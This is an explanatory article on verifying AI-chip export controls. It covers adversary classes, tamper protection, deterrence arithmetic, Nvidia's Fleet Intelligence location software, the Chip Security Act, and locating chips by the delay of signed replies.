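# Matching the security of verification to the strength of the adversary

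## Kinds of adversary, kinds of tamper protection, and when cheating is deterred

Verification means checking that someone keeps a rule or an agreement. The inspected party, such as a company that owns restricted computer chips or a state that has signed a treaty, must show that it complies. Technical papers often call this party the prover, and arms controllers call it the host when the equipment is on its territory. The verifier is whoever needs convincing, such as a regulator, an international inspectorate or a rival state.

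The inspected party usually has physical control of the thing under inspection, so it can interfere with the check by opening a sealed box, feeding a sensor false data, or altering the chip that reports on its own use. Protection against such tampering costs money, gets in the way of normal operation and can take years to develop, so a verifier has reason not to use more of it than the case requires. The amount required depends on what the inspected party is able to do and what it would risk. A seal that an intelligence service can defeat may be adequate for a firm that would lose its licence if the seal were found broken.

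Arms controllers have worked on this problem since the Cold War. It has recently come up again with AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States and other countries restrict exports of these chips, and researchers have proposed that the chips should report where they are or what they are computing.

### Who might cheat

Much of the vocabulary for AI chips comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report uses "adversary" as computer security specialists do, for anyone who tries to get round a mechanism, including a friendly company that evades a regulation. It distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting,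 they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives examples of each class of adversary and the level of protection it requires. American technology companies are minimally adversarial, and basic security measures are enough for them. Covert adversaries include international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments (IAPS names Huawei and the Russian company VK), and they require exceptionally secure hardware or software. Rogue states and their intelligence agencies are openly adversarial, and IAPS calls for provable security against them.

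The cooperative party, which does not try to cheat, is a useful starting point below all of these. It still mistypes serial numbers and loses track of servers when it moves them, so a check on it has to be accurate but needs no protection against deceit. A minimally adversarial party requires less additional protection than one might expect, because the threat of punishment provides most of the deterrence. IAPS thinks that even a satellite-positioning report, which researchers have falsified with about $200 of equipment and effort, is probably good enough for a company that depends on its regulator's good opinion.

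However, the classes combine the resources a party can put into cheating with its fear of exposure. IAPS lists "low resources" as a property of the minimally adversarial class, which is odd because that class includes American technology companies, some of them among the richest organisations in the world. IAPS justifies this by saying that they have little to gain and lack specialised means such as vulnerability researchers. But a rich company could hire those researchers if it wanted to, so the relevant measure is how much it would commit to cheating, which is separate from how much exposure would hurt it. The table below separates the two. It is a reinterpretation of the classes and not part of CNAS's scheme.

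| | Much fear of exposure | Little fear of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Few resources for cheating** | Minimally adversarial: a supervised domestic company | No class of its own: a disposable shell company |
| **Many resources for cheating** | Covertly adversarial: a treaty state, or a large multinational | Openly adversarial: a state that has decided to break with an agreement |

The top right-hand cell is hard to classify. A shell company that exists to buy one shipment of chips and then dissolve has no reputation to protect and few assets to seize. IAPS counts shell companies as covert adversaries, which fits when a wealthy buyer is behind the shell and wants to stay hidden, but fits badly when the shell has no such backer. Threats hardly deter a shell company without a backer, but it cannot pay for a laboratory attack on a chip, so a modest technical obstacle may stop it. A treaty state,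 by contrast, can pay for almost any attack, but could lose the treaty, its trade and its rival's restraint if it were exposed.

Sources disagree about how much tamper protection is needed against states. IAPS reserves its highest level of protection for the harder cases of export control and treaty verification, where deterrence has failed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts attackers into three tiers, with nation-states at the top, and asks for less. For the two lower tiers, it argues, tamper protection need only make circumvention more expensive than compliance, and for states it need only leave evidence that someone can find later. Both positions are reasonable, but for different states. Leaving evidence is enough against a government that fears exposure, but it won't deter one that has stopped caring. A government can also move from the first group to the second,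 for instance on the day it decides to leave the treaty.

Chip designers have begun to treat an adversary's budget and its secrecy separately. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) mainly aims to stop a secret, non-state project with a budget of perhaps $1 billion. Its more ambitious goal is to stop a state that attacks the chips openly. The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. That scale helps the defender because a $1 billion budget comes to at most $100,000 a chip, so the attacker can't afford an attack that needs more than $100,000 of skilled labour on each chip.

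### What tampering leaves behind

Kinds of tamper protection differ in what else the verifier must supply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives working definitions. Tamper-evident measures let an inspector notice interference quickly and cheaply but do not prevent it. Tamper-resistant measures make interference too expensive for some attackers, but not for all the relevant ones. Tamper-responding measures ("tamper-respondent" in the paper) react when they detect an attack, for example by deleting cryptographic keys when someone opens the enclosure. The paper reserves "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat.

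A tamper-evident seal deters cheating only if inspectors check it soon enough and the inspected party wants to avoid being caught. If a party can break the seal in January and finish training a forbidden model by May, an inspection in June will reveal the tampering too late to prevent the training. Where both conditions hold, the hardware requirements are much less demanding. CNAS judges that tamper-evidence could be sufficient for AI chips wherever occasional physical inspections are possible, and presents full tamper-proofing as a later stage that would make inspections less necessary.

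Tamper-resistance works without an inspector against attackers who lack the resources to defeat it, but it only delays those who have them. It works best where the attacker has to repeat the labour on every item. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a highly capable actor, but a backdoor that a state inserts during design, packaging or manufacturing spreads through a whole production run. Tamper-resistance in individual chips does not protect against such a backdoor.

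A tamper-responding device comes closest to working alone, since it can respond without anyone visiting it, but it needs electricity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that the safeguards may be inactive when a chip has no power, and suggests batteries or even a continuous power supply during shipment. The verifier also has to trust that the sensors will detect the attack. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) surveyed the field and found limited evidence that tamper-proofing succeeds in practice. AI chips are hard to protect because they run hot and exchange data at great speed, so cooling and cables must pass through any protective shell.

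### The covert adversary in cryptography

Cryptographers met the same problem earlier in secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result from private inputs without showing one another those inputs. For example, two companies could find out which of them bid higher without revealing either bid. For a long time researchers worked mainly with two kinds of dishonest participant. A semi-honest party, also known as honest-but-curious, follows the instructions but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A malicious party may do anything. Protocols designed for semi-honest parties were fast but gave weak security, and most of those designed for malicious parties were too slow to use.

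In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell proposed a middle case, the covert adversary, which may depart from the protocol's instructions in any way but does not want to be caught. They thought this described much of business, politics and diplomacy, where nobody can assume honesty but the embarrassment of being caught does real harm. Under their definition, a protocol has deterrence factor ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε.

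In the semi-honest protocol, one party prepares an encrypted version of the computation, called a garbled circuit, and the other party runs it. The first party could cheat by rigging the circuit, so in the covert version it must prepare two, and the second party opens one at random to check it before using the other. Someone who rigs one of the two has an even chance of being caught, so the detection probability ε is 1/2. With ten circuits, of which the second party opens nine, ε rises to 9/10. The weakest variant of the two-circuit version takes only about twice the work of the semi-honest protocol.

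A party that cheats in one run out of a hundred can be exposed in at most one run out of a hundred, however good the check is. Aumann and Lindell therefore define the factor as the chance of detection given that the party cheats. A protocol of this kind guarantees only a fair chance of exposure. They acknowledge that a party may cheat successfully and then learn the other side's secrets or bias the result.

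### When the threat is enough

How large must that chance be? A small calculation gives the answer. Let G be what the inspected party gains if it cheats and the verifier misses it, and L what it loses if the verifier catches it, both measured against the position of a party that complies. Let p be the probability of detection. Cheating then brings G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so its expected value is

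(1 − p)G − pL.

Compliance brings zero by definition. Cheating is the worse choice when the expression is negative, that is, when G is smaller than p(G + L), or

p > G / (G + L).

Suppose a company could gain $10 million by diverting chips and would lose $100 million in fines and lost business if the verifier found out. The threshold is 10/110, or about 9%, so even a rather poor check deters it. For a firm with the same opportunity but only $1 million to lose, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, so the check has to be very good. As the loss L falls towards zero, the threshold approaches 100%, which is the position of the openly adversarial party. If a party would come out ahead even after detection, because it keeps what it gained and the fine is small, L is negative and no probability of detection will deter it.

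The model accounts for resources through the cost of the attack, C, which the party must spend whether or not the verifier catches it. This cost lowers the threshold to (G − C)/(G + L). For the firm with $1 million to lose, an attack that costs $5 million lowers the required detection probability from 91% to 45%, and one that costs more than $10 million isn't worth making even if it would never be detected. Tamper-resistance, which makes attacks more expensive, therefore suits the disposable shell company, which is hard to deter with penalties. Tamper-evidence and a believable penalty are more useful against a rich party with much to lose.

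L is the loss a cheater expects if caught, which can be smaller than the penalty in the statute. If the company facing a $100 million loss thinks the authorities will impose it in only one of every ten cases they detect, and that it will otherwise just forfeit the gain, the effective L is $10 million and the threshold rises from 9% to 50%. Work on AI verification tends not to address what happens after detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, ends its analysis at detection and does not specify what response would deter cheating. Cryptographers have tried to raise L directly. In the scheme of *Calling Out Cheaters*, a party that detects cheating also obtains a certificate that can convince outsiders, such as a judge, and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences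 makes even a small deterrence factor sufficient.

The same arithmetic applies between states. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. In the model's illustrative units, compliance is worth 2.5 to a country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and the open race that follows detection 1.0. The gain from undetected cheating (G) is therefore 0.7, the loss from being caught (L) is 1.5, and cheating is deterred when the chance of detection exceeds 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. The threat to resume the race must also be credible. In this example it is, because the country that discovers the cheating gets 1.0 if it restarts its own programme and only 0.6 if it waits.

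With a detection probability of 32%, a country that cheats anyway, through miscalculation or because its stakes are higher than the verifier supposed, succeeds 68% of the time. Gan states explicitly that deterrence is a criterion about incentives. To hold the success rate of a secret advance to 10%, the two countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which is over three times the most that either would pay for in the example. The payoffs are invented, so the percentages should not be applied to real governments. But the difference between deterring and preventing cheating is real, and it matters most where a single success would be disastrous.

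### How many items to inspect

A verifier seldom has the means to examine everything. It picks items at random, and the probability of detection depends on how many it picks. Let f be the share of items that the party has altered, d the chance that an inspection of an altered item reveals the alteration, and n the number of items inspected. Each inspection exposes the cheating with probability fd and misses it with probability 1 − fd. If the inspections are independent, all n miss with probability (1 − fd)^n, and so

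p = 1 − (1 − fd)^n.

Suppose a party has altered 1% of its chips and the verifier inspects 100. If inspection never misses an altered chip (d = 1), the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If inspection misses half of them (d = 0.5), the chance is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. Both figures exceed the 9% needed to deter the company with $100 million to lose, for which ten inspections would have been enough with the perfect test and twenty with the poor one. Deterring the company with $1 million at stake requires a 91% chance of discovery, which would take 239 inspections with the perfect test and 479 with the poor one.

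Repetition can make a mediocre test good, but only if its misses are independent of one another, and they may not be. Suppose d is 0.5 because there is an even chance that the attacker has found a method the test cannot detect. Then either every inspection of an altered chip fails or every one succeeds. The probability of detection after 100 inspections is half of 63%, or about 32%, and it never rises above 50% however many chips the verifier opens. Correlated misses are the more realistic assumption against a party rich enough to rehearse its attack on copies of the equipment, and adding a second inspection method that works on a different principle then helps more than another hundred inspections with the old one.

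The cheat chooses the share f of chips to alter, but f must be large enough to serve its purpose. If a violation matters only at the scale of 10,000 chips, and the party owns 100,000, then f must be at least 10%, and 23 random inspections with a perfect test are enough to exceed the 91% threshold. Some schemes fail with far fewer alterations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a rule that keeps groups of chips apart to prevent anyone from joining them into one large training cluster, and notes that a small number of compromised devices might serve as a bridge between the groups. If ten altered chips among 100,000 were enough, 100 random inspections would find one of them only about 1% of the time. Verifiers would instead have to guard the few places where a bridge could sit.

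### The price of false alarms

In Aumann and Lindell's protocols, the honest parties announce that a party has cheated only if it has. Physical checks, however, can raise false alarms, which are signs of cheating that have innocent causes. Seals crack in the heat, sensors drift, and technicians open cabinets to replace a fan. Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over many inspections.

Suppose an untouched chip looks suspicious in 1% of inspections. A verifier that inspects 100 chips belonging to an honest party then has a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, chance of seeing at least one alarm. With a perfect test, it would have the same chance of catching a cheat who had altered 1% of its chips. With the imperfect test, the chance of at least one alarm for that cheat is 87%, counting both true and false alarms. If one in twenty inspected parties cheats on this scale, an alarm raises the probability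 that the inspected party is cheating from 5% to about 7%. That is too weak a basis for a regulator to revoke a licence or for a government to accuse another of breaking a treaty.

Punishing every alarm would be unjust, and it would also weaken deterrence, because complying would no longer protect a party from punishment. If an honest party suffers the loss L with probability q, the detection probability needed to deter cheating becomes (G + qL)/(G + L). In the example with $10 million to gain and $100 million to lose, a 20% risk of wrongful punishment raises that probability from 9% to 27%. It also costs an honest party $20 million on average, which gives it a good reason not to sign up.

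The verifier can require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it will then miss more cheating. Suppose a stricter standard cuts the false-alarm rate per chip from 1% to 0.01% but misses half of the altered chips. Over 100 inspections, the honest party's risk of an alarm falls from 63% to 1%, and the chance of discovering an altered chip falls from 63% to 39%. Both standards deter the company whose threshold is 9%, so the stricter one is better because it raises fewer false alarms. Neither deters the firm whose threshold is 91%, so the verifier needs more inspections, a better test or a larger penalty. A party that fears exposure is therefore cheaper to check and less likely to face a false alarm if honest, because the verifier can ignore doubtful signs and still deter cheating.

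Where the evidence of tampering lasts, a follow-up inspection can reduce the harm from false alarms. An inspector who finds a cracked seal can ask for maintenance records and open the unit before anyone makes an accusation. Tamper-responding equipment acts before anyone can investigate. Once an enclosure has erased its keys, an honest owner has lost the use of the chip, at least for a time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that in a cluster of thousands of chips, even a small rate of false alerts could interfere with training. If each of 10,000 enclosures tripped by mistake once every ten years, the operator would lose the use of nearly three chips a day.

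## Nvidia's location software and the Chip Security Act

Chinese companies cannot lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips without a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department. BIS decides on each licence before shipment, but a chip that was lawfully shipped to a cloud company in Singapore or Malaysia can still reach China through resellers or shell companies. BIS will not notice unless it has some way to locate the chip. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, called on the government to explore location checks as a way to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". Nvidia, the leading seller of these chips, has since announced that some foreign customers must use its own location software, and Congress is close to requiring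 a location check by law.

### How many chips go astray

Estimates of the smuggling differ by a factor of a hundred or more because they count different things. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that US authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of restricted processors have reached Chinese buyers through intermediaries, many of them in Southeast Asia. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that by December 2025, prosecutors had charged smuggling rings with trying to send China processors worth more than $160 million. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced only $13.4 million worth in transactions from 2022 to 2025. The two smaller sums cover deals that investigators could identify, while the estimate in the billions must also include shipments that nobody caught.

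In October 2026, Nvidia told *MIT Technology Review* that the chip diversion found by the authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips*. But this argument doesn't account for undetected diversion, and the dispute is largely about how much of that there is.

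The buyers that C4ADS traced worked on a modest scale, buying through research initiatives and shell companies and routing shipments through other Southeast Asian countries. Two larger cases involve established businesses, though the reports cited here give no verdict in either. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server manufacturer, faced an indictment for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

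The other case concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that C4ADS linked to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. That figure is the company's total reported purchases, not an estimate of what went to China. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed for more than a year on suspicion of diversion, and the company denies any wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the relationship by saying Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the processors. A count can establish that the processors were present when Nvidia looked, but it is little evidence of where they were a month later or who was using them.

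### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional maintenance tool for data centres. The tool, later named Fleet Intelligence, helps operators of large clusters see which processors are overheating, idle or about to fail. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads the processors' power use, temperature, workload, errors and software versions, and sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can view them. The agent cannot change any settings on the machine. Nvidia also said that its processors contain no tracking hardware and no "kill switch" for disabling them remotely.

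The software checks that a processor is genuine through attestation, in which a device produces a cryptographically signed statement about its identity or condition. Nvidia set out the steps in a technical description in May 2026. The agent requests measurements of the processor's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. The processor signs the measurements using certificates stored on the device, which trace back to Nvidia. The agent then sends the result to an Nvidia server, which compares the measurements with reference values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day, or whenever the customer requests it.

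Passing attestation is good evidence that a real Nvidia processor with unaltered firmware took part, because a forger would first have to extract a signing key from a genuine chip. However, attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software can monitor the older Hopper generation but cannot attest it, and it does not support anything earlier. The processors that C4ADS traced were A100s, H100s and models based on a chip called AD102. The software could not have attested any of them, because the H100 is a Hopper processor and the other two are unsupported.

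Nvidia has published much less about how the software establishes location. In its technical description, Nvidia says that customers can group servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud location into "compute zones", but it does not explain how anyone would check that the servers are really there. Before the release, an Nvidia official gave reporters a more promising account, in which the software would estimate a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. A fast reply limits how far away the chip can be. It is unclear whether audits will rely on this method. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not specified how it will verify location during an audit.

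The method of determining location matters because the owner controls the server on which the agent runs. If the location is a label entered at enrolment, the owner can enter a false one. If it comes from the server's internet address, the owner can route the traffic through another country. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, but a dishonest customer could modify it to report invented readings. Nvidia says that the integrity measurements are signed, but does not say the same of the temperature, the workload or the name of the compute zone. An owner could also keep a genuine processor in China and pass its signed messages through a server in Malaysia, which would give a false location with a valid signature.

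The easiest way to evade the software requires no technical skill. An owner can leave the agent off some machines, or disconnect a server and sell it. Nvidia would then receive no data from those processors, but it would also receive none if a server were out for repair, a network failed, or a customer had never enrolled.

### From an optional tool to a condition of supply

Use of Nvidia's location software was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia made the software generally available for free in May 2026 and began to attach commercial conditions to it in the autumn. According to Tom's Hardware, relaying a Bloomberg report, cloud companies in Southeast Asia now have to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. The status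 brings a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Even so, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

Nvidia announced a broader requirement on 30 November 2026, three days before Huang was due to testify at a public Senate hearing. "Neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI, must use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their processors when BIS audits them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the rule covers "some" overseas providers. Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar la ubicación de sus chips*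 (2026).

Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. That is fewer than the hundreds of thousands Nvidia operates in its own cloud service, and about as many as a single large customer might own. For example, the $4.6 billion of purchases linked to Megaspeed would have bought about 115,000 processors at an assumed $40,000 each, including a share of the server's cost.

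Coverage matters more for this software than for most inspection tools, because the usual sign of a smuggled chip will be that it doesn't report. Suppose a million chips have been exported, of which 10,000 have been smuggled and never report. If only a tenth of the 990,000 honestly owned chips are enrolled, another 891,000 chips don't report either, and a chip that doesn't report has about a 1% chance of being smuggled, about the same as one picked at random. If 99% of the honestly owned chips are enrolled, only 9,900 of them don't report, and the chance rises to about 50%, which is high enough to give investigators a usable list. A voluntary tool is unlikely to reach that level of enrolment. This is a strong argument for making enrolment compulsory, even though doing so wouldn't make the software harder to deceive.

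Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are where they should be. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has disclosed neither enforcement procedures nor penalties for these checks. Visits would cover some of what the software misses. The software reports only on machines that the owner enrols, whereas a visitor with a list of the serial numbers Nvidia shipped can ask to see every chip. However, the software can report between visits, when no inspector is there to see the chips.

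Neither check reveals who is using the chips. A Chinese company can rent processors over the internet without moving them, and the provider's location reports will still be true. The Commerce Department issued rules on this kind of remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

A group of House members led by Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced a companion bill. The Senate version gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on every chip the bill covered. It also required exporters to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip had left its authorised location, gone to a different user or been tampered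 with, including attempts to disable or spoof the location check (spoofing means feeding it false data that look genuine). Within a year, the Commerce and Defense Departments were to assess whether chips needed further mechanisms, which Commerce could then make compulsory.

That text treated tampering as something to report and left Commerce to decide how strongly the mechanism should resist it. Later versions gave the department more freedom. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to Bill Huizenga's office. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the mechanisms required under the committee's version could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. A legal attestation is a company's formal declaration that it has complied, and involves no cryptography.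 Commerce could therefore meet the law's requirement by collecting signed declarations, which would not stop a shell company.

The Budget Office also estimates that BIS would need ten additional employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress on how well the mechanisms work. Ten people cannot also inspect data centres around the world, so exporters, above all Nvidia, would do most of the checking.

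The bill then moved into the negotiations over the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had consented to the bill the day before. He was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed. Her sources said that the Chip Security Act and two related bills had undergone "minimal changes". As she describes it, the Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. When she reported this, Congress had not published the combined defence package and neither chamber had passed it. If the package becomes law before the end of the year and keeps the original 180-day period, the requirement would take effect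 around June 2027.

The words "inventory monitoring" might allow Nvidia to comply using Fleet Intelligence, which already monitors inventory, without adding a location check that withstands a dishonest owner. Whether it can will depend on the final text and on the regulations that Commerce writes under it.

### Feasible against whom?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argued that location checks would be unreliable at scale. It also raised security concerns, comparing the proposal to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the authorities. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in Clipper in 1994, and the chip never came into wide use. The comparison is a better argument against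 remote shutdown than against a location report, since a program that can only read data gives an intruder much less to exploit. But it does apply to any mandatory function built into the chip itself, because a single flaw would be present in every unit sold.

Chipmakers could also lose sales. The Budget Office expects BIS to refuse more export licences because of the bill, and customers may be reluctant to buy hardware that reports to an American company. In July 2025 China's government accused Nvidia of building "tracking and positioning" and remote shutdown into its chips, according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China, but it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October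 2026. Data-centre owners in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could share China's suspicion even if they have no wish to smuggle chips.

Supporters answer that the technology already exists. Foster, who designed chips in his earlier career as a physicist, told Reuters before the bill's introduction that Nvidia had already built much of what tracking requires into its products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. In September 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that having chips signal their position was also the cheapest option, according to Infobae. Supporters can respond to the fear of shutdown by pointing out that the Act would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not disable it.

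In November 2026 Foster went further, telling *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately conceded the point during technical discussions, saying "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster's account is weak evidence on its own, because he co-sponsors the bill and no one else has published an account of the conversation. Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later makes it more believable, because a company would be unlikely to require customers to use a location verification tool if it thought such verification could not work.

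Foster and the industry association may both be right, because feasibility depends on the customer. Software can easily report a chip's location when the owner wants the report to be accurate, and in that case "of course we can do this" is a natural answer. Keeping the report accurate when the owner is trying to falsify it is much harder, and for that task "untested" is a fair description. Coverage of 100,000 processors is evidence that the software runs on many machines, but not that it can withstand a dishonest owner, since Nvidia has published no results from anyone who tried to falsify its reports.

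### Which customers the software would deter

The software is best suited to monitoring an established cloud provider that needs next year's chips. Suppose such a provider could make $10 million by reselling some of its chips to a Chinese buyer, but would lose $200 million in future profits if Nvidia stopped supplying it. By the formula in the previous section, a detection probability above 10/210, or about 5%, would make cheating unprofitable on average. Fleet Intelligence combined with occasional visits should achieve that, even if a skilled engineer could fool the software. In this minimally adversarial case, stronger tamper protection would add cost and customer distrust for little benefit.

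The calculation assumes that Nvidia would cut off the provider, but Nvidia has reasons not to. It earns money from the customers it would be checking, and it has already sold any processor that is diverted. If the provider expects to lose its supply in only one of ten detected cases, the threshold rises to 33%. Nvidia has not announced any penalty for refusing to install the software, so customers have little reason to expect one for deceiving it. A legal duty to report diversion to BIS would help, because Nvidia would no longer be alone in deciding whether to punish a customer.

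The software does almost nothing to stop a shell company, which can buy from a reseller, never enrol, and close down once the shipment has left. It therefore has little to lose if caught and no need to attack the software. The November 2026 requirement applies to companies that rent out computing power and may not cover such a buyer. Checking buyers before the sale would be more effective, as would a chip that would not work for the wrong owner. Foster plans to propose such a chip control in 2027, in a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and make each processor verify its licence before connecting.

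The hardest customer to classify is the large, apparently respectable company that cheats in secret. The Super Micro indictment and the Megaspeed investigation both concern businesses with a great deal to lose, and if either set of suspicions proves correct, that risk was not enough to deter cheating. Such a company would enrol in Fleet Intelligence because refusing would attract attention. It could then pay engineers to alter the agent or relay the signed messages from another country. Against this covert adversary, a location label is no evidence of where the chip is, and a valid signature proves only that the chip exists. The check therefore has to rest on something the owner cannot falsify from the server, such as a signal's round-trip time to the chip.

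## Measuring a chip's distance by the speed of its replies

No message travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds cannot be in Beijing, more than 4,000 km away. An owner can defeat a location label by passing a chip's signed messages from China through a server in Malaysia, but the messages still need time to reach China and return. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne (IAPS, April 2024), was the first full proposal for using this limit to locate AI chips. Researchers had already used the technique to find internet users and to check where cloud companies kept data. Brass and Aarne concluded that chipmakers could add it cheaply through software and that it would deter most smugglers, although a determined state could get round it. Later cost estimates were higher. Researchers have since located real AI chips to within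 tens of kilometres, though not against an owner who was trying to cheat.

### Three ways to find a chip

The most precise method is to have the device work out its own position and report it. A satellite receiver is usually accurate to between 3 and 100 metres. But civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. In 2013 researchers at the University of Texas used this method to steer an $80 million yacht off course, and the ship's instruments showed nothing wrong. The signals also penetrate poorly into data centres. Europe's Galileo satellites can sign their signals, and an anonymous implementation plan that builds on Brass and Aarne's report suggests using these signed signals at data centres close to a restricted country. Those data centres would have to install antennas. A signature makes a signal hard to forge, but someone might still record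 a genuine signal in one place and replay it in another.

A device can also report clues to its location, such as the mobile-phone masts and Wi-Fi networks within range or its internet address, which the verifier looks up on a map. In a city this is accurate to between 50 and 500 metres. One researcher fooled such a system for less than $120. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys explains that this method is also expensive to run, because someone has to map the transmitters and keep the map current. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida describes a variant in which neighbouring machines regularly contact one another and notice when one has gone, which would expose the sale of a single server but not the removal of every machine in the room together.

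Measuring the delay of a reply is much less precise, with errors of 10 to 1,000 km. It probably needs no new hardware on the chip, but it needs a network of landmarks, which are servers at known locations that measure the delay. The table compares the methods using Brass and Aarne's figures.

| Method | Precision | What it needs | What it costs to falsify | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position reported by the device | 3–100 m | A receiver and a clear signal | About $200 | Minimally adversarial parties |
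| Network or radio surroundings | 50–500 m | Maps of transmitters or addresses, and usually an antenna | Under $120 | Minimally adversarial parties |
| Reply delay | 10–1,000 km | A signing key on the chip and a network of landmarks | A private line at thousands of dollars a month, or control of landmarks | Covertly adversarial parties, with some risk |

The delay method's low precision is acceptable for export controls, which mostly depend on which country a chip is in. Brass and Aarne expect the method to deter covert adversaries, who would struggle to keep a false location consistent all the time. They think it would also hamper open adversaries by making an illicit cluster more expensive to run and by occasionally exposing a false location, which regulators could then act on.

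### From a delay to a distance

To start a measurement, a landmark sends the chip a random number and notes the time. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends the result back. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature. The number has to be unpredictable, because otherwise the owner could have the chip sign numbers in advance and store the replies on a computer near the landmark. The landmark does all the timing, so the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock.

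Most AI chips cannot run this exchange by themselves, so the server's ordinary processor has to handle the messages. The implementation plan requires this processor to pass on only replies the AI chip has signed and never to hold the key. Otherwise the owner could take the server's processor to an approved location and leave the AI chip elsewhere.

If T is the round-trip time and v the speed of the signal, the chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark is

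D = v × T/2.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. A 5 ms round trip allows 2.5 ms each way, so the chip is within 500 km of the landmark if the signal went by ordinary fibre. If the owner might have a faster link, the limit is 750 km.

The time the chip takes to sign counts as travel time. If signing takes one millisecond, the landmark can show only that a chip in the same building is within 100 km, or within 150 km on the stricter assumption. The landmark can safely subtract only the shortest time in which any chip could produce the signature.

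Internet traffic also takes detours. Brass and Aarne traced a message from Moscow to a server in New York, 7,500 km away. It travelled 11,050 km, passing through Stockholm and Munich. A detour makes the chip look further away than it is, so the formula still gives a true upper limit on the distance, but a looser one. With several landmarks, the chip must lie inside all of their circles, and their overlap can be much smaller than any one circle.

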